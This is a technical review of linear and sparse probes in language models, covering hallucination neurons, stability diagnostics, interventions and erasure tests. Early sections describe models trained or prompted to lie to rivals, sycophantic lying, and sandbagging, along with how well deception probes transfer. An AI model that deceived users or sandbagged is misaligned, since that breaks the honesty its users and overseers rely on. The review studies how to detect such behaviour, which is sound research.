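Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the model had not discarded the bit. These probes had about twice as many training examples, including some with rivals, so Jayabahu doesn't attribute the whole improvement to separating the labels. Because the prompt also states the bit, the probes may only be reading a copy of the input.

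In a second experiment, results varied greatly with the choice of probe. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various instructions to deceive rivals. For one version of the instructions, a probe fitted to that version and a probe fitted to a reference version both classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly. On the same set of conversations with rivals, however, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each of 14 versions, the scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When the reference probe was used for all of them, every score was at least 0.875. Anyone comparing a concept across prompts or models should therefore check whether a difference persists when the probe stays the same.

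### Does failure to transfer mean separate concepts?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained dense probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

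A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each of them as a probe trained on that dataset alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model does have a general direction for truth, and that training on one kind of truth is not enough to find it. Their evidence shows that one linear probe can handle every case they tried. It is weaker evidence for a single shared concept, because a direction that works on all the datasets could be a sum of several specialised ones. Testing the joint probe on a kind of lying left out of its training would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

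They also found a measure that almost perfectly predicts how well one probe transfers to another dataset. If w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors of probes trained on the two datasets, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, then

similarity = (w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂)).

This similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising given that the formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. A probe whose outputs nearly match those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. Computing the similarity requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can explain a transfer failure but can't predict one before labels are available.

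Part of the failure seems to come from the model and not just the data. In the versions of Llama 70B and 8B without chat training, probes trained on other kinds of truth reached 0.74 at detecting lies that agreed with the user, but in the chat versions they reached only 0.62 and 0.59. Chat training appears to have moved this kind of lying away from the other kinds in the activations.

Probes trained on one topic often learn the topic instead of truth, so a common precaution is to pool several topics in the training data. For this reason, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) combined statements about cities, translations from Spanish to English, and true and false completions of facts in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* Their dense probe had 88.2% validation accuracy at the chosen layer of Gemma 2 2B, but only 55.2% in Llama 3.2 1B.

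Pooling did not remove the influence of topic. Palit and colleagues traced which sparse features, similar to SAE latents, contributed to the Gemma probe. The most informative feature responded to place names, and another to proper names and academic institutions. Their validation examples came from the same pool as the training examples, so the probe could have scored well by learning each topic separately. Training on two of the topics and testing on the third would be a stricter test.

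### Which directions transfer

If a dense probe mixes useful directions with artefacts, restricting it to the useful ones should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars tried this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), using principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Each component combines many coordinates, so a probe that uses few components isn't sparse in neurons, but building it also requires choosing which dimensions to keep.

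They trained probes on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using role-playing scenarios in which the model could lie. They then tested the probes on three other situations: reporting insider trading, denying it when asked directly, and sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a task. To see how well any small set of components could do, they chose components by greedy search on labelled examples of the new situation. They still took the weights from the role-playing data, and they scored the probes on separate examples of the new situation. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

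| Probe (AUROC) | Reporting insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, trained on role-playing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new situation itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On direct denials, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

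The role-playing data was enough to fit good weights, but not to choose which components to use. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe, the new probe transferred no better than one using all the activations. Keeping the components with the most variance was much worse than the greedy choice on the two harder situations. Even ranking the components by their weights in a probe trained on sandbagging, then refitting on role-playing, gave a score below chance on sandbagging. Sparsity therefore helped only when the search used labels from the new situation or other information about what would transfer.

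Yoo and Skapars used natural-language descriptions to choose which components to keep. They gave GPT-5 mini the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component and had it describe the contrast and rate how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. Keeping the 19 components that received the top rating twice closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. One highly rated component contrasted denials with detailed answers. The components with large weights in the role-playing probe more often reflected surface features, such as an explicit "yes" or "no".

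The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, with only 59 honest and 172 deceptive examples. The greedy search also chose one component for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging, and GPT-5 mini described that component as a contrast between medical leave and project updates. The component may carry a signal that the description missed. It may also reflect an artefact shared by the datasets, since GPT-4o labelled all of them and could have made the same mistakes in each.

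## Checking whether the selected neurons are stable and unique

A probe that still works on data from another source supports the detection claim. The localisation claim, that the concept is in these particular neurons, needs two more checks, and a probe with an excellent score can fail both. The search should find the same neurons when the training sample changes, and no other small set of neurons should predict the property equally well.

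### Two nearly identical neurons

Suppose neurons A and B have almost the same activation on every example. A probe with a weight of 2 on A makes nearly the same predictions as one with a weight of 2 on B, or with a weight of 1 on each. The total absolute weight is 2 in all three cases, so the L1 penalty is the same, and tiny differences in the data determine which neuron gets the weight.

If we replace the logistic loss with squared error, we can calculate how tiny. Scale the activations and the label to have mean 0 and variance 1, and minimise half the average squared error plus λ times the total absolute weight. If A has the higher correlation with the label, B gets a weight of exactly zero whenever

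r_A − r_B ≥ (1 − ρ)(r_A − λ)

where r_A and r_B are the neurons' correlations with the label and ρ is their correlation with each other. Let ρ be 0.99 and λ be 0.1, and let both neurons have a true correlation of 0.5 with the label. A lead of 0.004 is then enough to eliminate B. With 200 examples, chance alone gives the difference between the two measured correlations a standard deviation of about 0.009. So about a third of samples would leave only A in the probe, a third only B, and a third both, with almost no effect on the score.

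An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, favours splitting weight across neurons. A weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of 4, while a weight of 1 on each of two neurons gives a penalty of 2.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. They suggest iterative pruning, in which a researcher removes the selected neurons, searches again, and repeats. If the second set predicts the property as well as the first, the information is also available outside the first set.

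### When one neuron predicts poorly and several predict well

The number of neurons a probe needs is also ambiguous. A concept that takes several neurons to predict may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower features or a combination of independent ones, as the examples of "social security", athletes and living female footballers showed.

| Representation | Neurons that fire on a positive example | What else each neuron responds to |
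|---|---|---|
| Superposition | All of them | Unrelated things, mostly different for each neuron |
| Union | Usually one | Little outside the concept |
| Combination | All of them | Everything with one of the features, such as all living people |

Co-activation, meaning which neurons fire together, can identify a concept that is a union of narrower ones. If athletes come from five equally common sports and each sport has its own neuron, each neuron detects athletes with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, while the five together reach an F1 of 1.

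Distinguishing between superposition, combination, and a group of noisy copies of the same signal requires examples without the concept, because co-activation can't separate them. Noisy copies predict better together because their errors average out.

The difference matters for localisation because in superposition the group of neurons jointly represents the concept, whereas in a combination the probe may be the only thing that puts the features together. These distinctions also assume that all the neurons are in one layer. Gurnee and colleagues think that models almost certainly use superposition and composition across several layers, which a probe on one layer would miss.

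### The claim about hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination, where a model gives a plausible but false answer. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Ask the model each TriviaQA question ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers incorrectly without declining to answer.
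2. At each token, calculate how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output.
3. Average these contributions over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over the rest of the response.
4. Train an L1-penalised probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from those of true responses and from all the other tokens.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights and call them H-neurons.

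The measure in step 2, known as CETT, is

contribution of neuron j = ‖aⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ‖

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and vⱼ is the vector that it adds to the residual stream when its activation is 1.

In six models, H-neurons made up at most 0.035% of all neurons. On new TriviaQA responses, probes on these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. They also beat the random-neuron probes on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Five of the six also did better on questions about things that don't exist, but the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

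Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged, and obey harmful instructions, though compliance did not rise steadily in every model. They concluded that the neurons drive a general tendency to put compliance ahead of truth.

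They reported no comparison with random neurons for this experiment, so disturbing any neurons could have caused some of the change. They had also chosen the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model answered TriviaQA questions with the neurons suppressed, so the selection depended partly on the effects of intervention. They didn't measure whether a second search would select the same neurons.

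### Five diagnostics

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined H-neurons in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They proposed five checks as a minimum standard for localisation claims. If S is the set of selected neurons, the correlation check calculates

ρᵢ = the largest |ρ(i, j)| over all neurons j outside S

for each neuron i in S. Two other checks use the Jaccard similarity of two sets, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

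J(S₁, S₂) = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|.

| Check | What to calculate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The share of selected neurons with ρᵢ above 0.7 | Above about 30% |
| Bootstrap stability | The mean Jaccard similarity between selections from at least five resampled training sets | Below 0.7 |
| L1 against L2 | The share of selected neurons among the same number of top-weighted neurons in an L2 probe | Below 50% |
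| Intervention | The effect of suppressing or amplifying the neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold |
| Overlap | The Jaccard similarity between selections from different datasets or models | At or near 0 |

Suppose two searches each select ten neurons and have six in common. Together they contain 14 different neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Sharing eight gives 8/12, or 0.67, so two sets of ten must share at least nine to pass the threshold of 0.7. Two sets of four must be identical, since sharing three gives only 3/5. The same threshold is therefore stricter for smaller sets. Cavus and colleagues describe all their thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled limits.

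### Results on Gemma 3 4B

They tested Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, so the results cover only one model family. Each model has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, for a total of 348,160 candidate neurons. From each of the three question sets, they kept only the questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none. Their judge counted refusals as wrong answers so, unlike in the original study, a question that the model always declined to answer would count as a hallucination.

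| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| AUROC | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean bootstrap Jaccard | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Overlap with the L2 ranking | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The last three TriviaQA figures come from a repeat of the experiment, which selected ten neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.820.

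The detection claim holds up, at least on TriviaQA and BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues also say that their margins on these two datasets exceed the original ones, but the margins aren't comparable. Theirs are AUROCs minus 0.5, whereas the original margins are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. On TriviaQA, their balanced accuracy was 71%, below the 77% accuracy that Gao and colleagues reported for the same model.

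The results are much worse for the localisation claim. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. This suggests that the L1 penalty was choosing among correlated neurons, as in the example of A and B, but it doesn't prove that the alternatives would work equally well. If a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.7 with a partner, the partner's correlation with the label could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. Some of the correlation may also come from the measure itself, because the contributions of all neurons in a layer share a denominator and so tend to rise and fall together. Replacing each selected neuron with its partner and refitting the probe would be a more direct test.

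The bootstrap figures mean that the sets selected from two samples share about six of ten neurons on TriviaQA, six or seven of eight on BioASQ, and two or three of four on NQ-Open. Random sets of this size would almost never share even one, so the search was picking up a real signal. Two bootstrap samples have only about 40% of the original examples in common, so the check is fairly demanding. Even so, anyone who named the ten TriviaQA neurons as the location of hallucination would probably have named several others if the sample had been different.

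Low overlap with the L2 ranking is expected when neurons are correlated. If ten nearly identical neurons share a total weight of 1, each gets about 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.2, even if the ten carry most of the signal. The overlap check therefore adds little evidence beyond the correlation check.

### Overlap and transfer across datasets

In Gemma, the neuron sets selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons (Jaccard similarity 0.286). TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. Three of Gemma's TriviaQA neurons also appeared among MedGemma's BioASQ neurons. One of them, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, was also in Gemma's BioASQ set, and Cavus and colleagues propose it for further study.

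Random draws from all 348,160 neurons would almost never share four, but the four shared neurons may not be specific to hallucination. Unless a researcher rescales the inputs first, an L1 penalty favours neurons with large values whatever the label, so a few neurons might recur in searches for unrelated properties. Running the same search for a property that has nothing to do with hallucination would give a fairer baseline than random draws.

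The probes transferred better than the overlap between their neurons would suggest:

| AUROC on Gemma 3 4B | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| Trained on BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Trained on NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open probe reached 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two selections shared no neurons. Different neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal, which supports the detection claim and counts against the signal having a unique location. The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. The BioASQ probe's balanced accuracy on the other two datasets was about 0.50, which is chance level. The figures are also noisy, since the NQ-Open probe's AUROC on its own data was 0.628 in the first experiment and 0.702 in this one.

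All three datasets ask short factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) applied a similar procedure to five models and six more varied domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. For one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, so it mostly ranked the answers the wrong way round. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But the tasks also differ in kind, and misjudging the sentiment of a financial news sentence may have little in common with inventing a fact.

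When they repeated each search with five random seeds, the mean Jaccard similarity was 0.467, close to two of the three bootstrap results on Gemma. They take this to indicate a real signal, while Cavus and colleagues would treat it as a warning. Both readings are reasonable, because the similarity is far enough above chance to show that the signal is real, but still so far below 1 that the list of neurons must be partly arbitrary.

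### What happened when they suppressed the neurons

Cavus and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds.

| Accuracy | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| H-neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| H-neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

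They conclude that suppressing H-neurons has a statistically significant effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons. But the p-values they report, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, come from McNemar's test comparing H-neuron suppression with no change on the same questions, not with suppression of random neurons.

On TriviaQA, suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. That one-point difference is five questions out of 500. Cavus and colleagues report no test of the difference and no measure of how much the result for random neurons varied. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons appeared to raise accuracy by 1.8 points, while suppressing H-neurons lowered it by half as much. Suppressing random neurons is unlikely to improve a model's medical knowledge, so chance variation may be larger than the effect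 the researchers were looking for.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues' account could explain this, because a less compliant model might decline more questions, which the judge would count as wrong. But doubling the activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like a general disturbance. Cavus and colleagues also intervened on neurons with negative weights, which are more active when the answer is true, whereas Gao and colleagues intervened only on those with positive weights.

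Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the interventions damaged the model's general abilities. They also propose a stronger control for future work, intervening on neurons that correlate highly with the selected H-neurons. If suppressing these neurons had the same effect as suppressing the H-neurons, the effect would not be unique to the H-neurons.

Other attempts have found little or no effect on factual errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi set H-neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate within the same domain changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison missing from the Gemma study by intervening on both selected and random neurons in four models answering medical questions. Intervening on the selected neurons changed the output by 0.0042 more than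 intervening on random ones (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096), so the true difference could be zero. None of these results directly contradicts the original claim about compliance, which Gao and colleagues tested with other benchmarks.

### Stable selections can still be replaceable

Repeating the search can also be used to choose the neurons. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that predict errors in the references Qwen2.5 32B writes, with separate searches for titles, authors, years, venues and document identifiers. They fitted an elastic-net probe to each of 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits, a method known as stability selection. When they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, no neuron met that threshold.

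Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant neurons that pass is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where q is the average number of neurons selected in each fit, π is the required frequency and p is the number of candidates. With π at 0.6 and about 1.77 million candidates, this limit stays below 1 as long as each fit selects fewer than about 595 neurons.

Stability selection protects against selecting irrelevant neurons, but not against arbitrary choices between relevant ones. If each fit included exactly one of two identical neurons at random, each would appear in about half the fits and both would miss the 60% cut-off. The squared-weight part of the elastic-net penalty makes this less likely.

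Chen and colleagues directly compared suppressing the chosen neurons with suppressing the same number of random ones. In four of the five fields, the model's references were more accurate with the chosen neurons suppressed, but with only five fields to compare, the p-value was 0.062. Compared with leaving the model alone, suppressing the chosen neurons made titles and authors more accurate by about six percentage points each, barely changed document identifiers, and made years and venues less accurate.

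A selection can also be stable without being unique. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports mean Jaccard similarities of 0.67 to 0.76 between L1 selections from 15 different training sets, higher than most of the results for H-neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's stability, because the training sets shared roughly three quarters or more of their examples and the researcher used the settings that gave the most stable selections. The detector kept most of its accuracy when the selected neurons' activations were replaced with their averages, so the remaining neurons carried much of the same information.

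Even the definition of a neuron's activity can change which neurons a search selects. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons in one layer of each model by how well each predicted hallucination, once using the output of the nonlinear function and once using CETT. The two lists of 50 shared between one and four neurons, yet probes based on the two measures had almost the same AUROC. The selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in probes with fewer than about 50 neurons. In all four models, a probe using 500 random neurons from the best layer had an AUROC within 0.007 of the best probe's.

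## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

The model may not use the neurons a search finds, even if the search finds the same few in every sample and no other neurons predict the property as well. A probe's score is computed from the neurons' activations and doesn't measure what later layers do with them, even though the model's output depends on this. The most direct test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

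### Why a model can hold information it doesn't use

A neuron adds its output vector v, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Later layers respond to the neuron only if v overlaps with the directions they read. The probe doesn't use v, so two neurons with identical activations get identical scores, even if later layers respond strongly to one and not at all to the other.

Information can remain in the activations for several reasons even if the model doesn't use it. The residual stream carries each token's embedding up through the layers, so facts about the word remain available whether or not later layers use them. A neuron may also predict a property only because it responds to something correlated with that property. Or the information may be left over from an earlier step.

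Two works from 2021 drew attention to the difference between information a model encodes, which a probe can extract, and information it uses, which affects the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy's *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with showing that probes can extract features that a model has merely inherited from its word embeddings. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changed.

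### Four interventions and their controls

| Intervention | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Sets the neuron's activation to 0 | Zero may be an unusual value for this neuron |
| Mean replacement | Sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset | Several averages together may form a combination that never occurs |
| Patching | Sets it to its value in a run on another input | Can carry over other differences between the two inputs |
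| Removing a direction | Subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along one direction | Other directions may carry the same information |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the current token, 2 on average and 1 on another input. Zeroing the activation changes the residual stream by −5v, where v is the neuron's output weight vector. Replacing it with the mean changes the stream by −3v, and patching in the value from the other input changes it by −4v. The three tests can disagree just because they change the residual stream by different amounts.

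To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation vector h, one calculates

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

If u comes from a probe on one neuron, it has a single non-zero entry, so removing it is the same as zeroing that neuron.

Disturbing any neurons can harm a model, as the experiments on hallucination neurons showed, so a researcher should repeat each of these interventions on random neurons for comparison. The random neurons should match the selected ones in number and layer. They should also match in how much the intervention changes them, because many neurons are nearly inactive on most tokens, and zeroing an inactive neuron does nothing. *Refit the Probe* includes a similar control. It removes random directions along which the activations vary as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20%. No model lost more than 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy when these were removed.

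A second comparison measures damage to unrelated tasks. Suppose suppressing some neurons lowers a model's accuracy on questions about people's gender from 80% to 70%, while suppressing matched random neurons lowers it to 79%. The selected neurons clearly matter. But if accuracy on arithmetic also falls by ten points, they probably matter for something more general than gender.

### Removing neurons for French and for facts about people

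Gurnee and colleagues tested their French neuron by setting it to zero on every token and measuring the model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this raised the loss on French text by about 8% and left the loss on other languages nearly unchanged. If the loss on French had been 3, an 8% rise would add 0.24 and lower the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

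The same test on one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by 0.2%. From the same starting loss, that would lower the typical probability by about 0.6%. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. We would expect this if both models used a similar share of their neurons for the task, but the match could be a coincidence because the comparison covers only one neuron from each model.

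The other languages serve as a control for unrelated damage. The 8% result holds up well against this control, because zeroing a random neuron is unlikely to have such a large effect on one language alone. The 0.2% result is harder to interpret without knowing what zeroing a comparable random neuron would do.

Removing the neurons that predicted facts about people, by contrast, hardly changed the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest either that the model had computed the fact earlier and these neurons only responded to it, or that other neurons compensated for the loss. The removed neurons may be irrelevant to the answer in the first case, but the model may normally use them in the second.

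### Why a null result doesn't prove disuse

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is

Y = A or B,

so Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To this we can add a third copy, C, which nothing reads. A probe on any of the three nodes predicts X perfectly.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
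|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A and B to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set C to 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing A has no effect because B is enough to produce the right output, so this test cannot distinguish A from C, which the network doesn't use. Zeroing A and B together shows that the network depends on the pair, but a researcher who had found only A would not know to try this.

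Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does separate A from C, because it changes the output. This is the same as patching in A's value from a run in which X is 1. The reverse patch, which sets A to 0 when X is 1, doesn't change the output. Whether patching detects a neuron that the model uses can therefore depend on the direction of the patch.

The pattern reverses if the output is "A and B". Zeroing A then changes the output when X is 1, but setting A to 1 never does. If the output is the majority of three copies, neither zeroing a single copy nor setting it to 1 changes the output, even though the network reads all three. A null result in both directions is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use what the probe reads than a null result in one, but it isn't proof.

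In language models, too, other components can compensate when researchers remove one, which some call the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a large network's backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

### Neurons that predict and neurons that matter

Antverg and Belinkov found a large difference between removing information and replacing it. The first pitfall they describe is confusing rankings with classifiers. The second is judging a ranking by how well its top dimensions predict a property, without checking whether the model uses those dimensions. They tested the same rankings as before on multilingual BERT, where each layer produces a 768-dimensional vector for each word.

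They gave the model ordinary sentences in English, Spanish or French, with no words hidden. Normally the model reproduces each word at its output. They then changed the top k dimensions of one layer for every word that had the property, such as tense, and ran the remaining layers. Two measures describe the result:

- The error rate is the share of words that the model no longer reproduces.
- The intended-change rate is the share that turn into another form of the same dictionary word with a different value of the property. For tense, "makes" becoming "made" counts, while "makes" becoming "prepared" does not.

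The gap between the two rates measures unrelated damage.

In most configurations, zeroing up to about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. Zeroing 600 to 700 produced many errors, but most were meaningless punctuation. Good and bad rankings of the dimensions did not clearly differ, and in some cases zeroing the supposedly least important dimensions worked better.

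Their other intervention moves each dimension towards its typical value for a different grammatical form:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new value − mean for the old value)

where α is largest for the highest-ranked dimension. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions gave an error rate of 49% and an intended-change rate of 37%, so about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing 50 dimensions from the same ranking gave 1% and 0%.

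The next table gives the intended-change rate in the last layer at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping. The number of dimensions shifted is in brackets.

| Property | Linear probe's ranking | Gaussian probe's ranking | Class means, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

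When Antverg and Belinkov judged rankings by probe accuracy, the ranking by class means usually did worse than the other two. When they intervened on the top-ranked dimensions, it generally produced more intended changes with fewer dimensions, though on XLM-R the linear ranking did about as well. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best at choosing small sets for prediction, did worst. They conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

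However, the comparison favours ranking dimensions by the difference between their class means. The intervention moves each dimension in proportion to that difference, so for the same k, this ranking tends to change the activations most. A fairer test would give every ranking the same total change. This ranking also had a larger gap between the error rate and the intended-change rate, so it disturbed more dimensions that the model uses for other things.

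The pushes were also unnaturally large. Antverg and Belinkov set the largest α to 8, which moves the top dimension by eight times the ordinary difference between the classes. Later layers respond to such a push, which is good evidence that they read these dimensions but weaker evidence that they rely on them when activations stay in their usual range.

### Removing a direction may not remove the information

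*Refit the Probe* (June 2026) examines a common test in which a researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations, runs the model and measures the drop in accuracy. Researchers take a large drop to mean that the model needs the information, and a drop near zero to mean that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that removing the direction removed the information, which researchers can check by fitting a new probe to the altered activations.

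The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The experiments used small models trained to track something along a sequence, such as whether a running count is odd or even, or how deeply brackets are nested. For a transformer tracking nesting depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. For Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, accuracy on the odd-or-even task went from 0.987 to 0.988.

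An example with two activations shows how this happens. Suppose a layer stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but y is still in the layer and a new probe can read it from the second copy. The model fails if later layers read the first copy, but its behavior doesn't change if they read the second.

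In the experiments, removing the direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on nesting depth, but by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and on one about rearranging three objects. *Refit the Probe* concludes that neither result can show whether a model needs the information. A large drop is still useful for a localisation claim, though. If removing matched random neurons has no such effect, the drop indicates that later layers read this particular copy of the information, even if the layer contains others.

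To test whether the model needs the information at all, *Refit the Probe* uses the erasure method from *Amnesic Probing*:

1. Fit a linear probe and remove its direction from the activations.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe does better than chance, or until a fixed limit.
4. Remove all these directions while the model runs, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

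The small models had four layers of 128 activations each. On the two tasks where removing one direction had barely reduced accuracy, removing up to 100 directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Removing random directions eliminated at most 4%.

This reversal is less striking than it looks, because the erasure on these two tasks was mostly in the last layer, where the model presumably computes its answer with a linear step. If no linear probe can find the answer there, that step should fail too. The result on nesting depth is more informative, because the transformer's first layer already contained the information. Removing 32 directions there eliminated 83% of the model's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

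One training run of Mamba on the odd-or-even task was an exception. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, yet the model still solved the task. The information must have remained in a form that a linear probe can't read, so even a successful linear erasure doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

Erasure is also harder in wider layers. In pretrained models with 768 activations per layer, only four of 16 runs reached chance accuracy before the limit of 256 erased directions. Partial erasure still removed 71% of Pythia 160M's above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task and 89% of Mamba 130M's. Erasing random directions removed 2.4% and 1.3%, respectively.

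Choosing a layer by its probe score can also mislead. On nesting depth, the probe for Pythia 160M did best in layer 11, counting from 0, with 98.8% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy most in layer 7, by 30 percentage points. For Mamba 130M, the probe did best in layer 23, but removing its direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 46 points for the same test in layer 19. These drops varied widely between training runs, but in every pretrained model tested, probe accuracy and the drop from removing the direction peaked in different layers.

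Iterative pruning is the equivalent check for a sparse probe. If a second set of neurons predicts the property almost as well, a null result from zeroing the first set is weak evidence about whether the model uses the information.

### Changing the probe's input is not changing the model

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* applies patching and mean replacement to the dimensions that its L1 search selected for recognising machine-written text. It changes these dimensions in the stored activations, after BERT has processed each text as usual, and passes the result to a dense probe that uses all 9,216 dimensions.

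Patching in one direction replaced the selected values of a human text with those of a machine-written text of the same genre. This changed the probe's verdict from human to machine for 1.1% to 8.2% of texts, depending on which model had written the machine texts, or 10 to 16 times as often as patching the same number of random dimensions. Patching in the other direction changed 0.65% to 5.7% of verdicts, or 7 to 12 times the random rate. Mean replacement lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators. For Cohere's model, the drop was 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random dimensions.

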